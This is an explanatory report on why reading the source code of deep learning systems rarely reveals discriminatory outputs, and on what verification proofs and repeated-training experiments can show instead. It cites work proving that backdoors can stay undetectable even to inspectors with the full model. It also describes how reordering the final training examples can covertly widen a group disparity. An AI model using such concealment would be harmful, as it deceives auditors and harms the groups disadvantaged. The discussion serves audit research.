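# Why source code does not explain discriminatory outputs of deep learning models, and what other evidence can

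## What the code of a deep learning system contains, and what it leaves out

Deep learning is a way of making software in which a program adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit a body of examples. These weights replace the hand-written rules of ordinary software. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence on AI for policymakers, explains that an ordinary program follows instructions people wrote, while a deep learning model learns how to do a task from data.

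*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) listed loans, visas, tax audits and police attention among the matters that computers help to decide. When the results are worse for one race or sex, people often ask to see the source code. That is a sensible request for a hand-written program. If a programmer wrote it to turn away everyone from a certain postcode, a patient reader could find the line that does so. But the code of a deep learning system, Kroll and colleagues argued, shows how the system learns and not the rule it ended up with. A request for code may or may not produce the other parts of the system.

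### The parts of a deployed system

A company that builds a language model or a hiring tool starts with data, such as web pages or ten years of job applications and recruiters' assessments of them. People produced most of this material for other purposes, and developers often pay workers to label it. Engineers then write code to prepare the data. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) divides that code into steps such as removing invalid entries, generating artificial examples and converting the data into a form the model can process.

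Next, the training code sets out the architecture, meaning how the network's layers connect, and the procedure for adjusting the weights. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also includes the settings of the training run in this code. The result depends partly on chance, since the weights usually start at random values and the examples arrive in shuffled order. A computer can generate these random choices from one number, the random seed, and Kroll and colleagues point out that anyone who has the seed can replay a program's random choices exactly. The training run then produces the weights, without a programmer writing them.

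Serving code prepares each input, runs the trained model and processes the result. *The Model Openness Framework* (2024) calls this "inference code". In a hiring tool, the serving code would normally contain the cut-off between a pass and a rejection. A language model usually also receives a system prompt, a set of standing instructions in ordinary language placed before the user's input. A product may also combine several models. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, ChatGPT does this and adds content processing and web access. The cause of an odd output may therefore lie outside any one model's weights.

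| Part | Who or what produces it | Does "source code" usually cover it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data preparation code | Engineers | Yes |
| Training code | Engineers | Yes |
| Training data | The public, past decision-makers and paid labellers; developers select from it | No |
| Random seed | An engineer, or the computer itself | Only if someone wrote the value into the code or its settings |
| Weights | The training run | No |
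| Serving code | Engineers at the developer or at the firm using the model | Yes |
| System prompt | Staff at either firm | Sometimes, if the text sits in a file with the serving code |

The last column describes common usage, which isn't settled. *Algorithms Off-limits?* (Irion, 2022) defines source code, as the term is ordinarily used in computing, as a program in a source language, which a machine must convert before running. None of the trade agreements it examined, which restrict governments from demanding source code, defines the term. Litigants need a more exact definition. In authors' copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft, the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) defined source code to include computer code, comments, revision histories, formulas and engineering specifications. It left training data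 to a separate protocol that the parties were still negotiating. The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI also has separate requirements for information about the data, the code and the parameters (the weights and similar settings).

In news about AI, "open source" mostly means that a model's weights are open, rather than its source code, as People's Daily Online's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. A person who downloads an "open-source" model may therefore get the weights without the training code, and a litigant who demands source code may get the training code without the weights. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) observes that even the strongest openly released models typically come without their data, code or recipes. The release it describes, a pair of language models from Swiss public institutions,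 lists models, code and datasets separately and gives the chatbot's system prompt in its own appendix. Another fully open release, *SwaFlow* (2026), includes the order of the training examples as a separate item under its own licence.

### A hiring model with two weights

A toy example shows why it matters which part someone opens. Suppose an employer scores job applicants with this formula:

score = w1 × years of experience + w2 × club membership

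Suppose a program scores candidates using a formula with two weights and passes anyone who scores 5 or more. The formula represents club membership as 1 for members of a certain club and 0 for everyone else. All the candidates have six years' experience, and 80% of the women and 10% of the men belong to the club. The code contains the formula and the cut-off, but the two weights are in a separate file.

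| Weights (w1, w2) | Member's score | Non-member's score | Women rejected | Men rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | 6 | 6 | 0% | 0% |
| (1, −3) | 3 | 6 | 80% | 10% |

The code is identical in both rows and does not contain the word "sex". The only difference is one number in the other file.

Club membership is a proxy here, which means an input or combination of inputs that carries information about a protected trait without naming it. If equal numbers of women and men apply, eight in nine club members are women, so a penalty on members falls mostly on women.

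A reader can still see from the formula that club membership goes into the score, and one who knew the club might well ask why. But the reader can't tell from the code whether membership raises the score, lowers it, or has no effect.

### How training arrives at the weights

The −3 need not come from a decision to penalise the club. The employer might train the model on recruiters' past scores, in which candidates with six years' experience got a 6 if they were outside the club and a 3 if they were in it. In this example, training starts with weights of (1, 0) and one past candidate, who was a member.

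The model's prediction is 1 × 6 + 0 × 1 = 6, while the recruiter's score was 3. A loss function expresses the error as a single number for training to reduce. A common choice is the squared error, here (6 − 3)² = 9. The training code then computes the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. It is 36 for w1 and 6 for w2. The code moves each weight a small step in the opposite direction. With a step size of 0.01, w1 falls from 1 to 0.64 and w2 from 0 to −0.06. The prediction for this candidate is now 3.78, and the loss has dropped from 9 to about 0.6.

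That update also lowers the score for non-members to 3.84, which is too low. The next example, a non-member with a 6, raises w1 again. After a few hundred rounds of alternating between the two kinds of candidate, the weights settle very close to (1, −3), the only pair that fits both. If the recruiters had given everyone a 6, the same code would have settled on (1, 0). A deep network repeats the same cycle of prediction, loss and update, but it has far more weights and uses software to calculate each one's share of the error.

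Chance can also affect the outcome. Suppose the old records cover only club members, all with six years' experience and a score of 3. Any weights for which 6 × w1 + w2 = 3 fit the data perfectly, including (1, −3) and (0.5, 0). The first pair passes every non-member with six years' experience, while the second rejects them all. Because both fit the data equally well, the result depends on the starting weights, which are set by the seed. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) describes the same problem in real systems, where one set of training data or one training procedure can lead to many models, which may differ substantially in accuracy and fairness.

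### What counts as a discriminatory output

Kroll and colleagues note that computer scientists use "discriminate" neutrally, to mean telling one kind of thing from another, such as faces from objects. This report uses the word in its legal and policy sense. An output is discriminatory if it treats a person worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, or if it belongs to a pattern that disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification.

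The first half of that definition concerns an individual, for example whether this woman would have passed if she had been a man and everything else had stayed the same. The second half concerns groups, and analysis usually starts with a group disparity, which is a measured difference in outcomes or error rates between groups. A disparity is evidence of discrimination, though not yet a legal finding of it.

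In the toy model with weights of (1, −3), a woman and a man who submit identical forms always get identical scores, because sex isn't an input. Yet the model rejects women at eight times the rate of men. Whether that is discriminatory depends on facts outside the program. The employer would have some defence if club members really did the job worse, but very little if the recruiters merely disliked the club. And if someone included club membership in the formula to keep women out, the rejected women were treated worse because of their sex, even though the program never received sex as an input.

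A model can also discriminate even when overall rejection rates are equal. For example, if it marks down women who apply for engineering jobs and men who apply for nursing jobs, the overall rates for the two sexes might come out the same. An auditor who looked only at those rates would miss every case of discrimination.

### Three senses of "origin"

People who ask where a discriminatory output came from may be asking for any of three things.

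People who ask for source code may be looking for a human design choice. Cen and Alur give a clear example, though it doesn't involve discrimination. Around 2017, one of the objectives in Facebook's News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. The company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and toxic content. People chose that weight, and a description of the training procedure would have revealed it.

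Or they may want something in the training data or the training process. Kroll and colleagues describe a program that learns to select job applicants from biased human decisions. Data can also be bad for less obvious reasons. In *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, Suresh and Guttag (2019) distinguish, among other problems, errors in sampling a population from errors in choosing what to measure about it. A developer could make either error even if none of the recruiters in the records were prejudiced.

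The third possibility is the steps inside the trained model that turned this input into this output. For a rejected club member in the toy example, those steps are just 1 × 6 − 3 × 1 = 3, which is less than 5.

All three answers can be true of the same rejection. Someone chose to feed in club membership and set the cut-off at 5, past recruiters marked members down, and the model subtracted 3. But they place responsibility on different people and suggest different repairs. An employer could drop the input, retrain on better records, or change the −3 to 0 by hand. Any of these would work in the toy model, but in a model with hundreds of inputs, dropping one proxy may achieve little because the model can learn to rely on another during training.

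### From two weights to trillions

The code of a deep learning system can be short. Karpathy's *microgpt* presents a single 200-line Python file that trains and runs a small GPT, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. Commercial code is much longer, but in Karpathy's view "everything else is just efficiency". A large model can, however, have too many weights for a person to read. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Reading them at one per second would take almost 89,000 years.

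Size is only part of the difficulty, and arguably the smaller part, since a computer can search a long list quickly. In the toy model each weight has a fixed meaning, and w2 is the effect of club membership on the score. Adding one layer changes this. Suppose an intermediate node computes h = 3 × club membership − years + 6, with any negative result replaced by zero, and the score is years − h. A member with six years' experience still loses 3 points, but a member with nine years loses none, because h is then zero. The weight on club membership is 3 in both cases, so its effect depends on the other numbers in the model and on the candidate. A large network has many layers of such nodes, all unlabelled. The *International AI Safety Report* describes their features as patterns the model discovered during training, not ones a programmer put there.

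The code of a language model that screens CVs also doesn't list the facts the model might use, because the model takes in text. A first name, a women's college, a netball team or a two-year gap in employment could act as a proxy, alone or in combination, and the code would be the same if none of them did. A reader of the toy code could at least see the words "club membership" and become suspicious.

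In the toy model, the code shows the design choices, the recruiters' old scores show the source of the penalty, and the weights contain the penalty itself. Real systems rarely divide up so neatly, and investigators seldom get all the parts. They should ask which of these origins each kind of evidence about a discriminatory output can reveal, whether it comes from reading the code, running tests, searching the training data or studying the weights.

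## Theoretical limits on finding discrimination by reading code

Lawyers were asking for access to source code well before deep learning was common, mostly for programs whose rules people had written by hand.

### The case for disclosure

In "Technological Due Process" (2008), the American law professor Danielle Citron discussed computer programs that governments used to decide who could receive benefits, and that made systematic errors. A programmer who turns a statute into code can change what it means, and a claimant can't contest a rule that nobody will show them. Citron described this as adjudication in secret. Frank Pasquale's book *The Black Box Society* (2015) made a similar complaint about companies that use secret algorithms in finance and online search. In a 2014 article, Citron and Pasquale wanted regulators to see the datasets and programmers' notes behind credit scores as well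 as the source code, but the replies to them concentrate on the code.

Kroll and colleagues replied that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient to show that a process is fair. They begin by distinguishing static analysis, which examines a program's code without running it, from dynamic testing, which runs the program and examines the results.

Static analysis can establish facts such as what data a program takes in and where it branches, and sometimes properties that hold for every possible input. Aerospace engineers use it to ensure that guidance software never crashes. But both human readers and automated tools can miss errors. The Heartbleed security flaw came from a common programming error, yet it remained for two years in code that anyone could read, and commercial tools built to find that kind of error missed it too. Source code also doesn't show the program's environment,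 such as the version of other software it relies on, which can change what a line of code does.

A line rejecting a certain postcode is much easier to spot than a memory error, provided the programmer hasn't tried to hide it. Kroll and colleagues mention an annual contest to write code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves, for example by miscounting votes.

Dynamic testing has a different weakness because nobody can try every input. An analyst who tests a thousand applicants can't be certain how the program will treat the next one. Testing also doesn't show why two similar applicants get different results. A programmer may have written a special case for one of them, or the rule may be very sensitive to small changes.

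Kroll and colleagues recommend combining the two methods. If the code shows that a program treats a whole class of inputs alike, one test covers the class. In the toy hiring model, the code shows that only experience and club membership affect the score, so testing one club member with six years' experience gives the score for every club member with six years' experience. This works much less well for a deep network, because its code usually applies the same multiplications to everyone, and which applicants it treats alike depends on the weights.

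Kroll and colleagues add that nobody can check a learned rule directly against its designer's intentions, because the designer never wrote the rule. Some systems also update themselves after every decision, so a disclosed rule can be out of date before anyone has analysed it. They propose designing systems to produce evidence from the start. An agency could publish a cryptographic commitment to its program, a sealed record that it can't later alter, and then prove that the same program produced each decision. The agency could also prove that the secret program has some property, if a second program can check for that property.

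Jenna Burrell's "How the Machine 'Thinks'" (2016) distinguishes opacity caused by secrecy, by people's inability to read code, and by the mismatch between machine learning's calculations and human reasoning. Publishing the code addresses the secrecy, and hiring an expert addresses the inability to read code, but the mismatch remains. In *Seeing without knowing*, Ananny and Crawford list ten limits of transparency and object to the assumption that someone who can see a system can also understand and govern it. For example, a regulator might understand a hiring model perfectly but have no power over the employer.

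People who cite these arguments often conflate three claims that differ a lot in how much they prove: that no procedure can work out what every program does, that training code alone does not determine a model's weights, and that a disparity between groups depends on who applies.

### Rice's theorem

Kroll and colleagues cite a theorem by the mathematician H. G. Rice. He proved that if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it behaves that way.

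No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it discriminates. Suppose a perfect checker could take any program and report whether it ever treats a woman and an otherwise identical man differently. For any program P, we could write a hiring program that first runs P and, if P finishes, rejects every woman and passes every man. If P runs forever, the hiring program never decides on anyone, so it never treats them differently. The checker's result for the hiring program would therefore show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can determine this for every program, so the perfect checker can't exist.

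This limit is real, but it has very little bearing on any particular hiring model, because the proof depends on programs that might run forever. An ordinary trained network performs a fixed list of calculations and stops. If its inputs are also bounded and take only whole-number values, an auditor could in principle test every pair of applicants who differ only in sex. *FairQuant* (Kim, Wang and Wang, 2024) describes a small hiring network whose inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, experience from 0 to 5 years, and sex. These inputs allow 60 possible applicants, or 30 pairs, and a computer could check them all almost instantly.

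In practice, a network can have too many possible inputs to check them all. One of the networks that Kim and colleagues studied predicts credit risk from 20 facts about a person and has just nine hidden neurons (the nodes between input and output). It has more than 435 trillion possible inputs, which would take almost 14 years to check at a million per second. A language model with a maximum input length also has a finite number of possible inputs, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, the number of possible texts of 1,000 pieces is a 1 followed by 5,000 zeros.

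Rice's theorem also applies to hand-written programs, which people routinely check successfully. Kroll and colleagues accept that testing can establish specific facts about restricted classes of programs. So the theorem is a poor reason to think that deep learning is especially hard to inspect.

### What the training code leaves open

The claim about training code is a much stronger objection to code review. A reader can infer a property of the model from the code alone only if every set of weights that training could produce has that property.

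Zhang and Sun (2025) prove in *Correct-By-Construction* that no network structure is unfair in itself. If every weight is set to zero, the network is useless, but it gives everyone the same output and so can't treat anyone differently because of sex or race. The same structure will usually also allow unfair models. If sex were a third input to the toy formula, for example, its weight could be 0 or −3. Leaving sex out guarantees that identical forms get identical scores, but a group disparity can remain, as in the toy model.

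The code may not reveal a designer's intent to discriminate. Kroll and colleagues describe "masking", in which a prejudiced designer deliberately skews the training data or picks proxies so that the discrimination looks accidental. If the skew is in the data, the training code can be identical to what an honest designer would write.

Someone who also had the data, the random seed and the same computing setup could rerun the training and recover the weights, but that goes well beyond reading the code.

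Engineers can, however, write training code that guarantees something about every model it produces, although ordinary training code does not. Zhang and Sun start with a network that they have proved fair and then allow only updates that keep it fair. They prove that the finished model will give the same decision to any two people who differ only in the protected trait. Someone who checked the code and the proof would know that the model has this property without seeing its weights.

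### The same model with different applicants

Even the code and weights together don't determine a group disparity. In the table below, the toy model's weights stay at (1, −3) and only the applicants change. An applicant still passes with a score of 5 or more.

| Applicants' experience | Women in the club | Men in the club | Women rejected | Men rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Six years | 80% | 10% | 80% | 10% |
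| Six years | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Six years | 10% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Eight years | 80% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

With 40% membership in both groups, the disparity disappears. If men are more likely than women to join the club, it reverses. If everyone has eight years' experience, members score 8 − 3 = 5 and nobody fails. The same file could therefore produce a serious disparity for an employer in one town and none for an employer in the next. If rejection rates were equal, the penalty on members would no longer fall more heavily on women, though that wouldn't show the penalty was justified.

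For the same reason, a mathematical proof about group disparities has to assume a population. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) reports tests on three small networks, checking two definitions of fairness between the sexes under three assumed distributions of applicants. Such a proof applies to real applicants only to the extent that they resemble the assumed ones.

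### Proofs about trained networks

The best reply to the pessimists comes from researchers who prove properties of particular networks. They mostly study individual fairness, which requires that two people who differ only in a protected trait get the same decision. Whether a network meets this requirement doesn't depend on how many such people apply, so the proofs don't require assumptions about the population.

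In *Fairify*, Biswas and Rajan (2022) make two copies of a trained network and give them the same inputs except for a trait such as race. They then use a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of conditions, to look for a pair of inputs on which the copies disagree. The solver either finds such a pair, which proves a violation, or proves that none exists, unless it runs out of time first.

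The main problem is how long the solver can take. Each hidden neuron in these networks outputs either zero or a weighted sum, like node h in the earlier toy example, so the solver has two cases per neuron and up to 2ⁿ cases for n neurons. Ten neurons produce at most 1,024 cases, but the largest network Biswas and Rajan tested has 318 neurons, which could produce a 96-digit number of cases.

Fairify reduces the work by dividing the possible inputs into regions and removing neurons that always output zero within a region. In one region, which covered people in their eighties who worked 51 to 60 hours a week, it could remove 86% of the neurons. Within about 21 seconds, the solver found two 89-year-olds working 59 hours a week who differed only in race and got opposite results. This proves a violation, although the two may not correspond to real people.

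Biswas and Rajan tried this on 25 networks that predict income, credit risk or responses to bank marketing. The solver alone settled only one, even with 30 hours per network. Fairify found violations in 19 networks within 30 minutes each and in another three when allowed an hour. The last three remained undecided, and Fairify proved none of the 25 fair for all inputs. Partial results can still be informative. In one credit network, Fairify found violations in two regions and proved that the other 199 had none.

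Kim and colleagues' tool, FairQuant, makes the calculations much faster by using ranges instead of exact values. In their small hiring network, a candidate passes if the output is above zero. For interview scores of 4 or 5, the women's outputs must be between 1.49 and 2.65, and the men's between 1.0 and 2.36. Both ranges are above zero, so all these candidates pass, which proves that 12 of the 30 pairs, or 40%, get equal treatment. FairQuant then divides up the remaining inputs and repeats the check. It can't prove the whole network fair, because a woman with an interview score of 1 and three years' experience passes, while an otherwise identical man fails.

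Kim and colleagues tested 32 networks with up to 10,000 hidden neurons, and none took more than about eight minutes. All 32 had violations, and the share of possible inputs that could be proved fair ranged from 19% to 99.8%. The largest network, which predicts reoffending from only six input features, took 101 seconds and left no inputs undecided. A network with 200 hidden neurons and 13 input features took eight minutes, and only a quarter of its possible inputs could be proved fair. The number of input features seems to matter a great deal, perhaps more than the number of neurons. These percentages count every possible input equally, including combinations that no real person will ever have, so proving 90% of inputs fair doesn't mean that 90% of people are treated fairly.

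Later work has tried other methods. *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (2025) uses networks made of logic gates, which are easier to analyse. Verification succeeded within the eight-hour limit for every model except larger ones trained on German credit data. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (2025) describes a search through a network's possible paths of calculation, but the number of paths limited how far the search could scale, even on models built to be fair.

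Ma, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks*, change a network's weights to remove fairness violations. They select some people from the data, form a set of everyone similar to each one, and adjust the weights until they can prove that everyone within a set gets the same decision. The guarantee covers only these sets, but unfairness across the full datasets fell by about 96% on average.

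All of these proofs need the weights. Biswas and Rajan extract them from the saved model file and rewrite the network as an ordinary Python program with the weights filled in. This is static analysis, because they don't have to run the program on real applicants. Without the weights, the solver would have to consider every possible set of them, and Zhang and Sun's all-zero network shows that at least one of those sets is always fair.

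However, the toy model with weights (1, −3) automatically passes the basic fairness test because sex isn't an input. Biswas and Rajan partly address this gap by letting an auditor relax the comparison. For example, they ask whether an income model gives people of different races the same result even when their marital status also differs. An auditor of the toy model could similarly let club membership differ between a woman and a man, and would find a violation at once. But someone first has to suspect club membership and decide that it shouldn't affect the score, a judgement a solver can't make.

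Language models are harder still to check because they are far larger and because a CV has no single field that an auditor can switch from "woman" to "man" while leaving everything else unchanged. *Lumos* (2025) describes certificates for language models, including for bias when a protected trait changes, but these rest on random samples and a 95% confidence level. If 1,000 samples produced no failures, a standard calculation would still allow a true failure rate of up to about 0.37%. That may be good enough for many purposes, but it isn't a proof about every input. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved under standard cryptographic assumptions that some behaviour can stay hidden even from an inspector who has the complete model and its training data.

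## Experiments that hold the code fixed

Ordinary training code doesn't determine a model's weights, so it matters how much the possible models differ. If they all treated women and men about equally well, someone who read only the code would miss little. Researchers can measure the differences by running the same program on the same data many times and calculating the group disparity after each run.

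### Fifty runs of one program

Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small network to predict whether someone in California earns more than $50,000 a year. Their data covered 195,665 people, with ten facts about each, including sex. The network had one hidden layer of 64 neurons, and each run made 300 passes through the training data.

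Their main measure of disparity, average odds, compares the model's error rates for two groups:

average odds = ½ × (difference in true positive rates + difference in false positive rates)

The true positive rate is the share of high earners whom the model correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of everyone else whom it wrongly labels as high earners. Suppose a model identifies 80% of high-earning men and 70% of high-earning women, and wrongly includes 15% of the other men and 11% of the other women. The differences are 10 and 4 points, so average odds, the mean of the two, is 7%. A score of zero means that men and women have equal error rates. The score uses absolute differences, so it doesn't show which sex does worse.

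Across 50 runs, average odds varied between roughly 6% and 9%, but overall performance hardly changed. The F1 score, which combines the share of high earners the model finds with the share of its high-earner predictions that are correct, stayed between about 79% and 79.8%. A developer who looked only at F1 would have missed that some models had almost 50% more disparity than others.

Ganesh and colleagues then tested two sources of randomness separately. When they changed the starting weights across 50 runs but kept the order of the training examples, the spread in average odds mostly disappeared. When they kept the starting weights and changed the order, the full spread returned. They also measured disparity after each pass through the data. It rose and fell almost together in runs with the same order (an average correlation of 0.94), but runs with the same starting weights and different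 orders had a correlation of only 0.04. The pattern was similar on two other datasets and with two other measures of disparity.

The examples a model sees last in training affect its disparities most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models with different training histories and trained them all on the same final examples. The models' disparities converged within a single pass through the data.

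The toy hiring model shows how this can happen. Suppose the recruiters disagreed about club members with six years' experience, giving half of them a 6 and half a 3, and that each example moves the model's score for such members a tenth of the way towards the recruiter's score. The model's score will fluctuate around 4.5, a little below the pass mark of 5. If the score is 4.5 just before the last four members in the shuffled order, and all four have 6s, it ends at 5.02 and every member passes. If all four have 3s, it ends at 3.98 and every member fails. The model's accuracy is the same in both cases, because it matches the recruiters on half the members. But with 80% of women in the club, it rejects none of the women in the first case and 80% of them in the second.

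In the income data, predictions changed most often for high-earning women, the smallest of the four groups defined by sex and income. The share of them whose prediction switched at least once after the hundredth training pass was almost twice that of any other group. The model had too few examples of them for its predictions to stabilise, and extending one run to 3,000 passes didn't stabilise its disparity either.

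Someone could also exploit this deliberately. Ganesh and colleagues trained finished models for one more pass through the same data, ordered so that it ended with three lower-earning women for every high-earning one. This widened the disparity with little loss of overall accuracy, even in models trained with methods meant to reduce bias. It would be an effective form of the "masking" that Kroll and colleagues describe, because the dataset would still contain the same people. An inspector would need a record of the order, which a request for code or data may not produce.

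### When even the seed is the same

An investigator who has the code, data and seed often can't recover the same model by rerunning the training. Qian, Pham and colleagues, in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?* (2021), repeated training 16 times with identical code, data, seed, software and hardware, and got different models.

The cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out as 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes out as 0.6. A graphics processor divides a long sum among many parallel threads and may combine their results in a different order each time. Training repeats such sums many times, and the differences can grow.

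In one set of 16 runs on photographs of faces, the gap between the model's rates of positive results for men and women ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%. In another set, two runs scored 17.9% and 20.4% on a related measure, on either side of a 20% threshold that had featured in a US legal case. These were among the more extreme results. For one ordinary image-labelling network, the overall gap varied by less than 0.1 points.

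Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues also found in *Randomness in Neural Network Training* (2022) that rounding barely affected overall accuracy but had much more effect on results for some groups. In one task with photographs, accuracy was least stable for men and older people. The training data had 1,387 positive examples of men, compared with 22,880 of women. Engineers can make the additions run in a fixed order, but on some hardware this increased training time by as much as 746%.

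### Six runs of a speech model

In a 2023 summary of the income experiments, Ganesh cautions that they used small networks. Developers usually train very large models with gentler updates, which might make the order of examples matter less.

In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) used 460 hours of English audiobooks to adapt a speech recogniser built around a two-billion-parameter language model. Six of their runs differed only in the seed. All six started from the same weights, so the seed could affect only the order of the recordings and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. When they turned dropout off in four of the runs, 78% of the variation in the main measure remained.

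Ginjala and colleagues then tested the models on 26,471 recordings of people from different ethnic groups. The word error rate, the proportion of words a model gets wrong, was highest for Black speakers, and their rate varied by 4.68 percentage points across the six runs. A researcher with a single run would normally have reported an uncertainty interval only 1.76 points wide, because the usual calculation accounts for the choice of test recordings but not the seed.

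On audiobooks held back from training, the six runs' error rates differed by just 0.04 points. Yet a developer who used this usual test to choose between them would have picked the run that did worst on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers.

The study also compared the effect of the seed with that of a deliberate design choice, how heavily the system compresses audio before passing it to the language model. Ginjala and colleagues trained nine models, one for each combination of three seeds and three compression settings, which ranged from 168 units of audio per ten seconds down to 63. Their main measure was the difference between the highest and lowest error rates among ethnic groups, divided by the overall error rate. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in that measure and compression for 8.3%.

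For gender and age it was the other way round, with compression accounting for 87.5% and 90.8%. The seed also mattered less with more training data. At 460 hours it caused more variation than compression in 23 of 30 comparisons, but at 960 hours of more varied speech, in only six. Commercial developers often train on far more than that, so their models may well be less sensitive to the seed, and the 4.68 points can't be assumed to apply to another product.

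### Bias over the course of one run

The training code also determines when training stops. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) examined versions of Pythia-6.9b, an openly released language model, saved at different points in its training. They gave the model sentences that mention people in two occupations and use "he" or "she" to refer clearly to one of them. Some questions asked for that person's gender, and others asked about the second person, whose gender the sentence left open.

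For about 80,000 training steps, the model did roughly as well when the right answer was "male" as when it was "female". After that, it became more accurate and more confident on "male", and its performance on "female" fell behind. On a measure that takes confidence into account, the gap was 0.05 at 80,000 steps and 0.73 later on. A cruder measure, which counts only the model's top answer, showed almost no change at 80,000 steps. Stopping there would have lowered accuracy by 1.7% on a standard test of predicting a passage's last word.

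This looks different from the income networks, whose disparity rose and fell from one pass to the next, because here a gap opened and stayed open. But Pythia-6.9b comes from one training run, and the five seeds in the study only shuffled the order of the answer options. The same code with another training seed might have produced the gap earlier, later or not at all. Someone reading the training code could find the total number of steps but could not tell that the 80,000th was important.

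### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers usually pretrain a language model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller set of instructions and good responses. A different company often does the fine-tuning, and it may have no access to the data or code from pretraining.

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) tried to separate the effects of pretraining, fine-tuning data and the random seed on 32 cognitive biases. Cognitive biases are systematic errors of judgement, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". The 32 included stereotyping, but most had nothing to do with protected groups.

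They took two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction data and on the other's, with three seeds for every combination. They then compared the models' scores on all 32 biases. Models resembled those with the same pretraining more than those with the same instruction data, the opposite of what we would expect if the instructions caused the biases. On a scale where 1 means perfectly distinct clusters, grouping by pretrained model scored 0.104 and grouping by instruction data scored 0.028. Neither grouping was tight, but the first was clearly better than chance. The same pattern appeared among fine-tuned versions of two other models.

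The seed had a smaller effect overall, though it sometimes moved the score for a particular bias from near zero to much higher. Three seeds are too few to measure well how much the scores vary between seeds. The two pretrained models also differ in both architecture and data, so the experiment can't show which part of pretraining was responsible. The study didn't test whether discrimination follows the same pattern. If it does, a company that fine-tuned someone else's model could hand over all its own code and data without revealing the main source of the discrimination.

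### Choices in the code that change disparity

Code still matters. In *Moving beyond “algorithmic bias is a data problem”* (2021), machine learning researcher Sara Hooker argued that people are too quick to treat bias as purely a data problem. According to FinRegLab's summary of the paper, design choices that can hurt groups with little data include the length of training and the use of differential privacy, which adds noise during training to protect the people in the data.

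Newer tests support her on privacy. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reports that private training lowered accuracy and widened the accuracy gap between groups under all settings except those that already worked badly without it. A reader who found differential privacy in the code could therefore reasonably guess that it had widened the gap, though the size of the effect depended on the other settings.

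Code is most informative when it includes a fairness constraint, because the programmer writes the intended effect into the training objective. *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026) tested such a constraint on a model with no hidden layers. In the table, the parity gap is the difference between two groups in how often they get a positive result. The opportunity gap is the same difference among people who should get a positive result, and its sign shows which group does better.

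| Seed | Parity gap without constraint | Parity gap with constraint | Opportunity gap without constraint | Opportunity gap with constraint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 19.28 | 8.60 | +14.21 | −6.49 |
| 1 | 19.74 | 9.91 | +21.11 | +3.05 |
| 2 | 18.52 | 9.00 | +12.87 | −4.78 |

In three runs of the same code, the constraint roughly halved the parity gap each time, as a reader of the code would have hoped. But in two of them it also reversed the opportunity gap, so that a different group had the advantage.

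Other attempts to reduce bias are less dependable. Qian and colleagues found that 15 of the 22 techniques they tested worsened at least one measure of bias. One technique had a lower bias score than the ordinary model in a comparison of single runs (6.1% against 7.8%), but a higher score when averaged over 16 runs (8.7% against 7.4%). Fixes can also interfere with each other. Ganesh and colleagues found that ending the training with equal numbers of high-earning and lower-earning women reduced disparity on its own, but combining this with a standard method that gives more weight to under-represented groups made the model biased against the majority.

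Sometimes the code explicitly lets the data determine which group a rule affects. *Fairness Theatre* (2026) examines a correction step applied to the predictions of an early warning system. Its rule treats whichever group has fewer records as the disadvantaged one. The seed made almost no difference, and in all 20 runs the step changed 706 predictions about international people and none about domestic people. Someone who understood the rule but had not seen the data would not know whose predictions it would change.

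The choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns gradients into weight updates, can affect disparity. In *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026), the common optimiser SGD gave higher accuracy and smaller gaps than Adam, another optimiser, on photographs of celebrities, but Adam did better on another image dataset. A reader can easily find the optimiser's name in the code, but couldn't tell from it whether the gap had grown or shrunk.

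Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, presents the same difficulty after training. A single setting in the serving code may turn it on. Suppose all the applicants have six years' experience and an engineer rounds the toy model's weights to whole numbers. With weights of (1.2, −2.1), club members score 5.1 and pass, but rounding to (1, −2) lowers their score to 4 and they fail. With weights of (0.9, −0.45), members score 4.95 and fail, but rounding to (1, 0) raises their score to 6 and they pass. Non-members pass in every case, so the same instruction creates a disparity in the first model and removes one from the second.

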